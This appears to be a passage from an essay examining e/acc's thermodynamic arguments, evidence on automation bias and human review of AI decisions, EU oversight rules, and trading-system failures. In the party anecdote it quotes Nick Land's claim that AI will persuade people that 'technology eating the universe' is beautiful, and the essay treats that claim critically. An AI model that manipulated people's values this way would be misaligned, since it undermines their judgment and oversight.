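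Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. A process that releases 10 *kT* of heat is about 22,000 times as likely as its exact reverse, so processes that give off a lot of heat rarely run in reverse. England used similar reasoning in 2013 to estimate the least heat a bacterium must give off when it copies itself.

Verdon and Bayeslord need to compare two different futures, not one future with its reverse. England has also studied that comparison, but the energy each history disperses is only one factor in it. Another is how easily the system can reach each outcome. Coal in a cellar would disperse far more energy if it burned, but it can lie there for a century if nobody lights it. So the claim in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* that the universe "exponentially favors" matter that captures more energy is true at best when other things are equal, which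 they never are in human history.

Thermodynamics also permits too many outcomes to support a claim about history. A kingdom can ban foreign trade for two centuries, or an empire can collapse, without breaking any physical law. Even if the universe aimed to disperse energy, humans would contribute little. The Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight and turns nearly all of it into heat without our help, while civilisation uses about 20 trillion watts.

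The argument also changes its measure partway through. In an early step, matter turns free energy into entropy, which is roughly disorder, but by the fifth step civilisations turn free energy into "utility". A warehouse fire produces a lot of entropy and hardly any utility. Physics defines entropy but not utility, so the word that makes the conclusion attractive did not come from physics.

### Fisher's theorem

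For the fourth step, Verdon and Bayeslord cite a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. In their summary, average fitness changes in proportion to the variance in fitness. Strictly, the theorem covers only the part of the change that natural selection causes, and only the variation that offspring inherit.

Something similar holds for markets. Suppose half of an industry's capital belongs to firms that grow by 10% a year and half to firms that grow by 30%. The average growth rate is 20%. After a year the faster firms own about 54% of the capital, so the average rises to about 20.8%. If every firm had grown by 20%, the average would not have changed. The average rises in this way as long as firms reinvest what they earn and keep growing at the same rates.

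But "fitness" here means only growth, so a firm that grows by hiding the dangers of its product counts as very fit. Selection also uses up the variety it depends on. The faster-growing firms will eventually own almost everything, and average fitness will then stop rising. Maintaining variety requires a supply of new firms, which a law against monopolies might help to provide, so the theorem is not an argument against regulation in general.

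It also assumes that some of the population survives. People can learn from a thousand start-ups that fail separately, but a mistake that killed everyone would leave nothing to select from. The physicist Steve Hsu, who interviewed Verdon in mid-2026 for the podcast episode *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, suggested that worried people would accept plenty of variety if somebody reduced the risk of disaster for humanity. Verdon answered that nobody can make that trade, because removing extreme outcomes removes the great inventions too. But drug regulators routinely make a version of it by letting companies try many compounds on a few patients first.

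Verdon and Bayeslord's better argument against central control is that officials know too little about a complicated society to steer it well. Economists made this argument long before e/acc, and it doesn't depend on Fisher. It usually supports the view that markets serve people better than planners do, which is different from saying that people should serve markets.

### From what is favoured to what is good

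Even if the first five steps were sound, the sixth would not follow, because a claim about what tends to happen doesn't by itself establish what anyone should do. Gravity tends to cause landslides, but it doesn't follow that we should help cause them. The argument needs a further premise, that the outcome the universe tends towards is good.

A reader's comment below *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* illustrates the point with a doctor who could treat your mother's cancer but declines. He explains that it is the "will of the universe" that she die and her nutrients feed younger living things. The example can be made harder for e/acc by adding that a tumour's cells multiply faster than the cells around them and capture more energy.

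Verdon's best reply is that he cares about what lasts rather than what is winning now. He told Hsu that he wants to maximise "the coherence time of civilization", or roughly how long it can last. A tumour usually dies with its host, while a civilisation that can cure cancer will probably outlast one that can't, so the doctor should treat your mother. Verdon can also explain why her pain seems to matter, because he regards pain as a rough signal that survival is at risk. He thinks we should aim at survival itself, since people who pursue pleasure directly can end up playing slot machines and taking drugs.

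This view gives the right answer in the ordinary case, but for an odd reason. On this view, the doctor treats your mother because it helps civilisation to last, so the reason may disappear if she is old and the treatment is expensive. Some tumours also outlive their hosts. One cancer of dogs has survived for thousands of years by spreading between animals during mating, and vets are still right to treat it. A dying man's pain is an excellent reason to give him morphine, even though it no longer warns him of anything he can avoid.

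Verdon told Hsu that suffering is "not even an objective thing" from the standpoint of physics, whereas we can measure free energy. That is a fair reason to prefer free energy as a measure, but it doesn't show that more free energy is better, and no equation in physics implies that we should maximise it.

A universe without experience could also score well on the measure. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* dismisses the worry about "zombie" intelligences, which would be clever but not conscious, arguing that conscious ones would outcompete them. Verdon and Bayeslord give little evidence for this. If they were wrong, their measure would rank a galaxy of efficient machines that feel nothing above the world we have now. They compare our attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Earth was the centre of everything. But that belief was a mistake about where the Earth is, and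 valuing human lives doesn't involve a claim about their location.

Verdon has another argument that doesn't depend on a cosmic will. He told Hsu "Accelerate or die", because people who refuse new technology will lose to those who adopt it. This is sometimes true. A trading firm that makes every order wait for a person may well lose to one that doesn't. But the argument shows only that each competitor has a reason to join the race, even when all of them would be better off without it. It could equally support an agreement to slow down. Verdon thinks that such an agreement would require a dangerously powerful world government and that America and China would both cheat. He may be right, but this is an argument about politics, and someone could accept it and still think the race is a misfortune.

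### Optimists who want the machine to serve people

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen identifies with e/acc and has called Land his favourite philosopher, but his stated view is milder. In a 2023 manifesto that Lê quotes, he says of the "techno-capital machine" that "It serves us". On this view, markets and machines are good because they make people richer and healthier. Arkin defends robots and Emanuel defends medical AI in the same way.

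In practice Andreessen and Land would oppose many of the same laws. They would differ if the most profitable machines stopped making people better off, because Andreessen would then lose his reason for supporting them, which Land never shared. Left-wing accelerationists, who wanted to use capitalism's technology to get beyond capitalism, also had human ends in mind. Noys, who coined the movement's name as a critic of it, writes in *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (2025) that very few of these left-wing accelerationists seem to be left.

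Verdon tends to use both kinds of argument. He promised Hsu longer lives, better health and protection from asteroids, and in the same conversation called energy capture a much better measure of progress than happiness. He could drop the thermodynamics if what matters is the benefits to people, but if what matters is energy capture, he has no reason to insist on those benefits, welcome as they are. In *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, a 2026 a16z crypto podcast, Verdon debated Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who wants to accelerate more carefully so that people don't lose control and power doesn't become concentrated.

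### Changes since 2025

Verdon's politics have softened somewhat. He told Hsu and his colleagues that he used to want no centralisation at all and now thinks some balance is necessary. He could imagine accepting some regulation of AI, though none of the current proposals, and for now he would prefer to have none. He also hopes for a "symbiotic outcome" in which people and machines improve each other. He said that he had deliberately taken an extreme position online to counterbalance the people who feared AI, so some of the early rhetoric may have been tactical. But he repeated the argument from free energy in person. (He also has a commercial interest in the subject, since his company, Extropic, is developing chips for energy-efficient AI.)

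Land told Sobchak that the acceleration "isn't progress" but "a kind of entropy with speed attached". He had never said it was progress for people, so the remark need not be a sign of disillusionment. He still hopes for a world of tiny competing states, according to VICE's *Sunset on the Dark Enlightenment*, a report from his San Francisco party, though he doesn't think anyone expects one soon.

At the same party, the musician Grimes asked him whether the machines could serve human ends or whether AI would eat the universe. According to The New Yorker, he answered that "A.I. will persuade you that technology eating the universe is more beautiful". Even if AI did persuade her, her change of mind would be poor evidence for that view, since AI would have caused it.

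## Does a human reviewer make decisions better?

Experiments can show how well people check a machine's decisions, though not whether people ought to serve a process. Defenders of human control hope that reviewers will catch the machine's mistakes. Emanuel and others who would let the machine decide expect reviewers to miss many of those mistakes and add some of their own. The older comparisons of experts with formulas don't settle this, because they tested the two against each other, whereas a reviewer sees the machine's answer before giving her own.

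### The work that automation leaves to people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why people make poor supervisors of machines that rarely fail. Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, noticed that engineers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operators the rest. That usually includes taking over when something has gone wrong, which is harder than anything the machine does in normal operation.

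Automation also takes away the practice operators need to take over from it. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with few adjustments, while a beginner keeps overshooting the target. Someone who has watched an automatic plant for years may have become a beginner again. She will also know less about the plant's current state. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes early for their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who has to respond to an alarm within seconds can't do that.

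Monitoring an automated system is difficult. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where little happened. Engineers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

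Bainbridge's most serious objection applies to reviewers of any kind. A company installs a computer because it decides better than the operators, then asks them to check its decisions. She called this "an impossible task". If the computer weighs more factors than the operators can, and does so faster, they can't follow its steps as it works. They can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, and the company bought the computer because it didn't trust their judgment about that.

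Bainbridge's objection is overstated as a general rule, because it is often easier to recognise a bad answer than to produce a good one. A trader who could never have found a profitable order can still see that it is for a million shares instead of a thousand. The objection is much more convincing where the machine's wrong answers look like its right ones.

She proposed that operators run the plant by hand for part of each shift, or practise on simulators, and that automatic systems should fail in obvious ways. The most reliable systems might therefore need the most spending on training, which is a problem for a company that automated to save on staff. She also knew of a plant where managers had to be present throughout the night shift to keep the operators from switching the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much people care about using their skill, a concern similar to Wiener's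 when he objected to organising people like ants.

### Automation bias

Researchers began running experiments on automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output unchecked, in the 1990s. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who flew a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored the instruments. According to Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, each of 80 students used a joystick to follow a moving target and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had a computer that announced these events and told them what to do. These students knew that the computer could be wrong and that the instruments never were.

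There were 100 events. The computer failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| Average per student | With the computer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the computer didn't announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

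The students followed about two thirds of the wrong instructions, although the instruments on the same screen contradicted them. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six. Yet they guessed that the computer's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. So warning reviewers that a machine makes mistakes isn't enough, because these students already thought it made more than it did.

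The 1999 abstract reports that people without the computer did better, but this is true only of the 12 events on which the computer failed. Over all 100 events, the students with the computer did better because it helped them respond to the other 88. Someone who cares about average performance would keep the computer, though someone who thinks crashes come from the 12 failures might not.

The same researchers tried several remedies. In a later study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, pairs were as likely as people working alone to miss events and to follow wrong instructions. Training about automation bias reduced how often people followed wrong instructions, but not how often they missed events. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that telling professional pilots they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who felt accountable, whether or not they had been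 told this, checked more often and made fewer errors, but this may only mean that conscientious pilots tend both to feel accountable and to check carefully. Pilots also tended to "remember" seeing evidence that had not been there, which is a reason to be careful with reviewers' own accounts of how they check.

Students and pilots may not be typical. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They usually then got advice, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right or wrong.

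People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% predicted chance of changing an answer on the AI's advice. The chance was 25% for people with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. If so, a short course on AI could make reviewers worse at their job.

But changing an answer isn't always a mistake. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit and showed the aircraft clearly, people identified only 2.65 out of 5 correctly on average, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to defer to an adviser that some descriptions credited with "extensive testing and training". Even so, people changed only 23% of their answers. Advice that is right half the time contradicts about half of all first answers, so people deferred in a little under half of the disagreements,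 assuming that hardly anyone dropped an answer the adviser had confirmed.

### People, machines and the two together

Experiments on automation bias show how reviewers fail, but not whether a machine would do better without them. To find that out, a study has to measure the person alone, the machine alone and the two together on the same task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Because the experiments used different scales, the paper expresses each difference in performance in standard deviations, the usual measure of how much results vary.

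On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the combined systems, so the result is directly relevant to human review.

The average conceals two opposite results. Where people were better than the machine, the pair beat both by 0.46. Where the machine was better, the pair fell 0.54 short of the machine. One group of researchers had used the same design for several tasks, and two of them illustrate the difference:

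| Share correct | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and her colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust themselves. Someone who knows birds notices when the AI has named the wrong one, but someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one can't tell which of the AI's answers to reject. If they are right, tasks move from the second row of the table to the first as the AI improves, even though the reviewers have become no worse.

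Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average. Dividing the work in advance, so that the person and the AI each do the parts they are better at, might help more, but only three of the experiments tried it. The results also varied widely for reasons that Vaccaro and her colleagues could not explain, so the averages are a poor guide to what will happen in a particular office.

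### The arithmetic of review

A calculation shows how a fairly good reviewer can make a good machine's decisions worse. Suppose a trading program proposes 1,000 orders, and 5% of them are mistakes. A trader who reviews every order catches 40% of the mistakes and wrongly blocks 3% of the good orders.

- Of the 50 bad orders, she stops 20 and lets 30 through.
- Of the 950 good orders, she blocks 28.5 on average.

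The number of errors rises from 50 to 58.5. The trader is 13 times as likely to block a bad order as a good one, so she isn't careless. But there are 19 good orders for every bad one, which gives her many more chances to block a good order by mistake.

To put this generally, let *p* be the machine's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of its correct decisions that she reverses. Per case, she removes *pd* errors and adds (1 − *p*)*f*. She reduces the total only if *pd* is greater than (1 − *p*)*f*, which we can rearrange as:

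*p* > *f* / (*d* + *f*)

For this trader, the break-even rate is 0.03 / 0.43, or about 7%. If the program made mistakes in 10% of its orders, she would cut the errors from 100 to 87 per 1,000 orders. At 5%, the firm would make fewer errors without her.

An error count gives every error equal weight. Suppose instead that a bad order costs the firm ten times as much as missing a good one. The break-even rate becomes *f* / (10*d* + *f*), which is 0.03 / 4.03, or about 0.7%. If we count a missed good order as one unit of loss, the program alone loses 500 units, and with the trader it loses 328.5. The trader therefore increases the number of errors but cuts the losses by about a third. Two managers who agree about everything she does could still disagree about whether to employ her if they assign different costs to the errors.

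A ratio like this is plausible when a refusal leaves things as they are. A trader who blocks an order forgoes a profit, and an officer who holds fire can often try again later. It is less plausible for a doctor who replaces the machine's diagnosis with another one, because a wrong diagnosis does the patient about as much harm whoever made it.

The rates also change with the machine. Bainbridge's operators stopped paying attention because so little went wrong. Suppose the program improves until only 2% of its orders are mistakes, and the trader, who now rarely sees one, catches only 20% of them. The break-even rate rises to 13%. The program's error rate is now further below break-even, both because it makes fewer mistakes and because the trader catches a smaller share of them. Haste also lowers the share caught, and an officer who must approve military targets in seconds may catch almost no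 mistakes.

One solution is to show the reviewer fewer cases. Suppose the program marks 100 of its 1,000 orders as doubtful, and 30 of the 50 mistakes are among them. If the trader reviews only those 100, she stops 12 bad orders and blocks about two good ones, and the total number of errors falls to about 40. She can also spend ten times as long on each order. This approach depends on the program marking the right orders. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, makes the same point about offices that appoint competent reviewers but give little thought to which outputs reach them.

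### Studies with recent models

Almost all the experiments that Vaccaro and her colleagues pooled were done before doctors and officials began using large language models. The newer studies, many of them medical, show the same pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial, published that year by Everett and colleagues, in which doctors received an AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. Both groups made better diagnoses than doctors using conventional resources, but neither did clearly better than the AI alone.

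In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) gave 101 American physicians real questions that general practitioners had sent to specialists. Each wrote plans for six patients, using conventional resources for two, GPT-5.4 for two and any resource they liked for two. Access to AI improved the plans, but physicians with AI still scored below leading models used alone.

Automation bias doesn't explain this result, because the physicians often left out the AI's good recommendations. If they had included them, the combined plans would have been better than both the physicians' plans and the AI's, so the physicians evidently had something to add. Those who used the AI exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with it on average, so they may not have tried very hard to reconcile its recommendations with their own.

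Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each about skin conditions. After answering, the physicians saw the answers of an AI system called CORA, with supporting passages it cited from medical texts, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

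These counts make it possible to apply the break-even formula to real reviewers. They imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions and wrong in 92, an error rate of 12.5%. The physicians' final answer was right in 31 of the cases CORA got wrong, so they caught 34% of its errors. They also overruled 67 of its correct answers, or 10%, and got those cases wrong. The break-even rate for these physicians is about 24%, nearly twice CORA's error rate. The physicians and CORA together made 128 errors, compared with the 92 they would have made if the physicians had accepted every answer from CORA.

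In this experiment, CORA used Llama-4 Scout, a model that a clinic can run on its own computers. When Chanda and colleagues used GPT-5 instead, the system answered 93% of a larger set of questions correctly. Physicians with the same habits would be less likely to improve on that accuracy.

The cited passages were supposed to make checking easier. When physicians thought that at least one passage supported CORA's answer, they were much more willing to accept correct advice, but they also switched from a right answer to CORA's wrong one in 15 of 23 cases. When they saw no support, they made that switch in 2 of 25. The numbers are small, and the passages weren't assigned at random, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. Still, the physicians didn't reliably distinguish passages that proved the answer from passages that were only about the right disease.

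Some recent results are more favourable to reviewers. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists read tissue samples with and without AI. Accuracy fell with AI in only 32 of 5,264 readings, and only 12 of these met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. But the AI's displayed answer was wrong only 120 times, so a pathologist who always accepted it would rarely have been wrong. The trial is therefore good evidence that this AI was safe to consult, but weaker evidence that pathologists would catch a less accurate AI's errors.

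Research on judges gives a better reason to keep a human reviewer. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, reports that judges often override the scores. Meehl thought an expert should overrule a formula only in rare cases like the professor's broken leg, and most judges seem to do it more often than that. But one study found that some judges outperformed the algorithm. When researchers gave a model more information, it predicted those judges' decisions better and the weaker judges' decisions worse. This suggests that the better judges were using relevant facts that the algorithm lacked. A court that could identify these judges would have good reason to let them override the score, but not to let every judge do so.

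Giving a person the final decision is also only one way to combine her judgment with a machine's. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases, in which groups of several people and several AI models were more accurate than people alone or models alone. The two made different errors, which partly cancelled out. A physician in such a group contributes knowledge but cannot overrule the others. She is also less responsible for the result, which would trouble anyone who wants a particular person to answer for it.

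AI can also help human reviewers. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether debt cases met the requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against someone who has not responded to a claim. An AI assistant that pointed them to the relevant passages raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut their time by more than a quarter. It would be worth testing whether similar help enables people to catch more of another AI's mistakes, though two AI systems might well miss the same mistakes.

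Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who knew they were in a study. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes research on oversight as mostly artificial checking tasks and theory, with little about what overseers do at work. Such studies probably make reviewers look better than they are on the job, since a physician who answers 16 questions in half an hour has no time to get bored or lose her skills.

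### Rules that require oversight

Many governments require human oversight anyway, and the European Union has written automation bias into its law. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that companies use to select job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. In particular, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

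- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

This largely overlaps with the tests of time, information and authority for a real decision point. But Article 14 doesn't set the share of errors an overseer must catch, and Skitka's students knew their computer could be wrong. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, adds that the law's focus on providers neglects other causes of the bias, including the design of the system and the context in which people use it. Even with an excellent interface, a recruiter may miss errors if the employer allows only 20 seconds per applicant.

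For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Suppose such a system reports 1,000 matches, 50 of them false, and each reviewer errs at the trader's rates. If their judgments are independent, both miss a false match 36% of the time, so 18 get through instead of the 30 that would get past one reviewer. But either reviewer can also block a true match, and together they block about 56. Total errors rise to about 74, though fewer people suffer for a false match, which is presumably the rule's purpose.

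Real reviewers are unlikely to be that independent, since they look at the same picture and the same output. In the study by Skitka and her colleagues, pairs did no better than individuals. But those pairs worked as a crew, while the Act requires separate checks, which may keep each person from leaving the checking to the other.

None of this applies to high-risk systems yet. The rules were originally due to apply to most of them from 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives the dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and migration, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which changed the dates, attributes the delay to late preparation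 of technical standards and late setting up of national authorities.

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people can't do what most of them require. He also argued that these policies make it easier for an agency to adopt a bad algorithm, and let the agency and its supplier blame the overseer when something goes wrong. He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and get public approval before using it.

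Green's demand for evidence is hard to object to, but it should also apply to officials who decide without an algorithm. If an agency can't show that its reviewers improve on an algorithm, that doesn't mean the officials who made the decisions before the agency adopted it were any better.

The law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price disagree about how far to trust algorithms, but in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) they agree that lawmakers fall into the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A lawmaker notices that an algorithm lacks some human ability and adds a person to supply it, assuming the combination will have the strengths of both. The hotel-review experiment shows why this assumption is a mistake.

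Crootof and colleagues propose that lawmakers regulate the whole system of people and machines, as they already do for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. Besides requiring a human reviewer, the law would regulate how a screen presents the evidence, how long reviewers work and what their employer rewards. They say it should also state what the person is for. The roles they list include correcting errors, keeping things going when the machine fails, protecting the dignity of the people it affects, taking responsibility, slowing a process down and preserving a job.

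A reviewer can succeed in one of these roles while failing in another. The trader who raises errors from 50 to 58.5 fails to correct errors, but she might be useful for slowing the program down. Asaro's argument from dignity doesn't depend on accuracy, so it wouldn't be refuted by reviewers catching few errors.

### What would settle it

To find out whether human review improves decisions in a particular use, a trial should give similar cases to the machine alone, to people alone, to people who review all the machine's decisions, and to people who review only the doubtful ones. It should record how many of the machine's errors the reviewers catch and how many of its correct decisions they reverse, since average accuracy doesn't show either. Somebody other than the supplier should decide beforehand how much worse one kind of error is than the other. An agreement rate, like the 95% target in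 Utah's acne pilot, can't replace these figures, because a physician who approved everything would score 100%.

The trial needs many cases if the machine rarely makes mistakes. Estimating a 40% catch rate to within ten percentage points takes about 90 machine errors. At an error rate of 5%, that means checking about 1,800 cases against the right answer, and at 0.5% about 18,000. Organisers can reduce this work by planting cases in which they know the machine's answer is wrong, and making sure that nobody acts on those answers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on such cases and ensuring that overriding the machine doesn't harm their careers. Bainbridge's warning applies to planted errors. If they are too frequent, reviewers will stop trusting the machine, and the trial will measure how they treat a worse machine than the one they have.

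It should also run long enough to show whether reviewers lose interest or skill. A reviewer who improved decisions in her first month may make them worse by her third year, particularly if the machine has improved in the meantime.

Sometimes nobody can find out whether a decision was right. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, we never learn whether he would have committed a crime if released. In war, people don't agree on which attacks are proportionate, so an experiment could measure how often reviewers notice that a target is a school, but not whether they were right that an attack justified the deaths it caused.

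## Can a person step in at machine speed? Evidence from finance

A reviewer can stop a program's mistakes only if she sees them before they take effect. On a stock exchange she usually doesn't, because programs place and cancel orders faster than anyone can read them. Trading firms stopped approving many orders individually well before anyone talked about AI agents, and no law required them to. Finance therefore has about 20 years of experience with machines that act without a person's approval, including two famous failures that regulators investigated in detail.

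### The race for speed

The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and it trades in Chicago. SPY is a fund that owns shares in those companies and trades in and around New York. Their prices should move together. When one moves first, a trader can buy the cheaper one, sell the more expensive one and keep the difference.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, measured how long these price gaps lasted. The median fell from 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011. Competition shortened the gaps but hardly changed the profit on a typical one. According to *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate. Even in 2005, a typical gap closed in about a seventh of that time.

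Trading has become much faster since. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* found that the average race to trade British shares at an out-of-date price took 79 microseconds (millionths of a second). More than 8,000 races could run one after another while the grandmaster was still looking at the board. Each share in the FTSE 100 index had about one race a minute, and races made up about a fifth of all trading. An average race earned only about two pounds, but the profits added up to roughly £53 for every £1 million traded.

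A firm can't leave the race without losing customers. Suppose it offers to sell SPY at $500.00. The E-mini jumps in Chicago, and SPY is now worth $500.05. The firm tries to cancel its offer before any of its nine rivals can buy at the old price. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If all ten firms are equally fast, the seller loses nine races out of ten, and if it makes a trader approve each cancellation, it loses all of them. It then has to charge its customers more to cover the losses, and they will go to a faster firm.

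All ten firms would save money if none of them bought faster equipment, but any firm that stopped buying it on its own would lose. In 2010 Spread Networks opened a cable between Chicago and New York that cost about $300 million and cut a signal's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Once some traders used it, their rivals had to pay for it too.

Verdon's "Accelerate or die" fairly describes this race, but the race depends on a rule that exchanges could change. Budish and colleagues propose replacing continuous trading with an auction about every tenth of a second, in which everyone who trades gets the same price. A firm three milliseconds faster than its rivals would then benefit only if news arrived in the last three milliseconds before an auction, or about 3% of the time. This would remove most of the reward for speed, but a tenth of a second is still far too short for a trader to approve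 anything. Auctions a minute apart might give a trader enough time. Exchanges already open and close the day with an auction, so the idea isn't absurd, but an investor who wanted to sell at once would have to wait.

### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell by several percent within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. Staff of two US regulators, the CFTC (for futures) and the SEC (for shares), reconstructed the day from trading records. Their findings, which they released that September as part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, start with a decision that people made. Prices had been falling because of worries about Greek debt, and a mutual fund company wanted protection against further losses. What followed took less than 14 minutes:

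1. At 2:32 p.m. the company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The company had set it to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then began to sell them again. From 2:41 to 2:44 the price fell by about 3%.
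3. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price fell another 1.7%.
4. At 2:45:28 a safeguard at the Chicago exchange automatically stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds.
5. Trading resumed at 2:45:33. The price steadied and then rose.

The 9% rule had a serious flaw because it could make the program sell faster even when no new buyers had appeared. If other traders exchange 100,000 contracts in a minute, the program sells about 9,000 in the next. If they then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 200,000, it sells about 18,000. On 6 May the program finished selling in about 20 minutes. A sale of the same size within the previous year had taken the company more than five hours, with traders doing part of the work by hand.

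(The regulators' staff didn't yet know about Navinder Sarao, a trader in west London whose program had been placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to this practice, known as spoofing, in 2016. How much he contributed to the crash is still disputed.)

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues compared the fast programs' trading in the E-mini that day with the three days before, and found that its pattern did not change when prices fell. In such abnormal conditions, the programs' usual trading was enough to make things worse.

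A machine paused trading at 2:45 under conditions that people had chosen long before. The pause lasted five seconds, which is long enough for an alert trader to notice that something is wrong but hardly long enough to find out what. Other programs had plenty of time to send new orders. The recovery is therefore poor evidence for human judgment in a crisis, though it may be good evidence for judgment exercised beforehand. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an official advisory committee concluded that the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds might be too short if big news broke. One crash can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, since nobody knows what the price would have done without it.

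People did step in elsewhere that afternoon. Many share-trading firms had set their systems to stop after a large price move so that staff could look at what was happening. That was sensible for each firm, but buyers disappeared while staff were looking. Orders to sell "at any price" were matched with bids that nobody had expected to trade at, some as low as a cent. More than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from those of minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

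Smaller crashes are over before anyone could intervene. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025), a study of price shocks that last a few seconds at most, notes that their speed severely limits what staff can do. But Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, found that in at least 60% of the shocks they examined, most of the price change came from a single order rather than from programs reacting to one another. If so, a limit on order size, set the day before, might have prevented many of them without anyone having to react quickly.

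### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in American shares. On 1 August 2012 a fault in one of its programs cost it more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault back nine years.

In 2003 Knight stopped using a trading program called Power Peg but left it on its servers. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and counted the shares it had traded, so that it would stop when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the system and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked without it. In late July 2012 a technician installed new code to replace Power Peg but missed one of eight servers, and nobody checked his work. The new code used the same switch that had once turned Power Peg on, so when customers' orders arrived, the eighth server began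 running the old program, which without the counter didn't stop when an order was complete.

Over the next 45 minutes, the program turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders and 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold short another $3.15 billion of shares, which it would have to buy back. Getting out of these positions cost it about $10 million for every minute the program had run.

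No one could have reviewed 1,500 trades a second, but 45 minutes is a long time to leave a faulty system connected to the market. Knight also had a warning an hour and a half before the market opened. Starting at 8:01 a.m., its system sent staff 97 e-mails that described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

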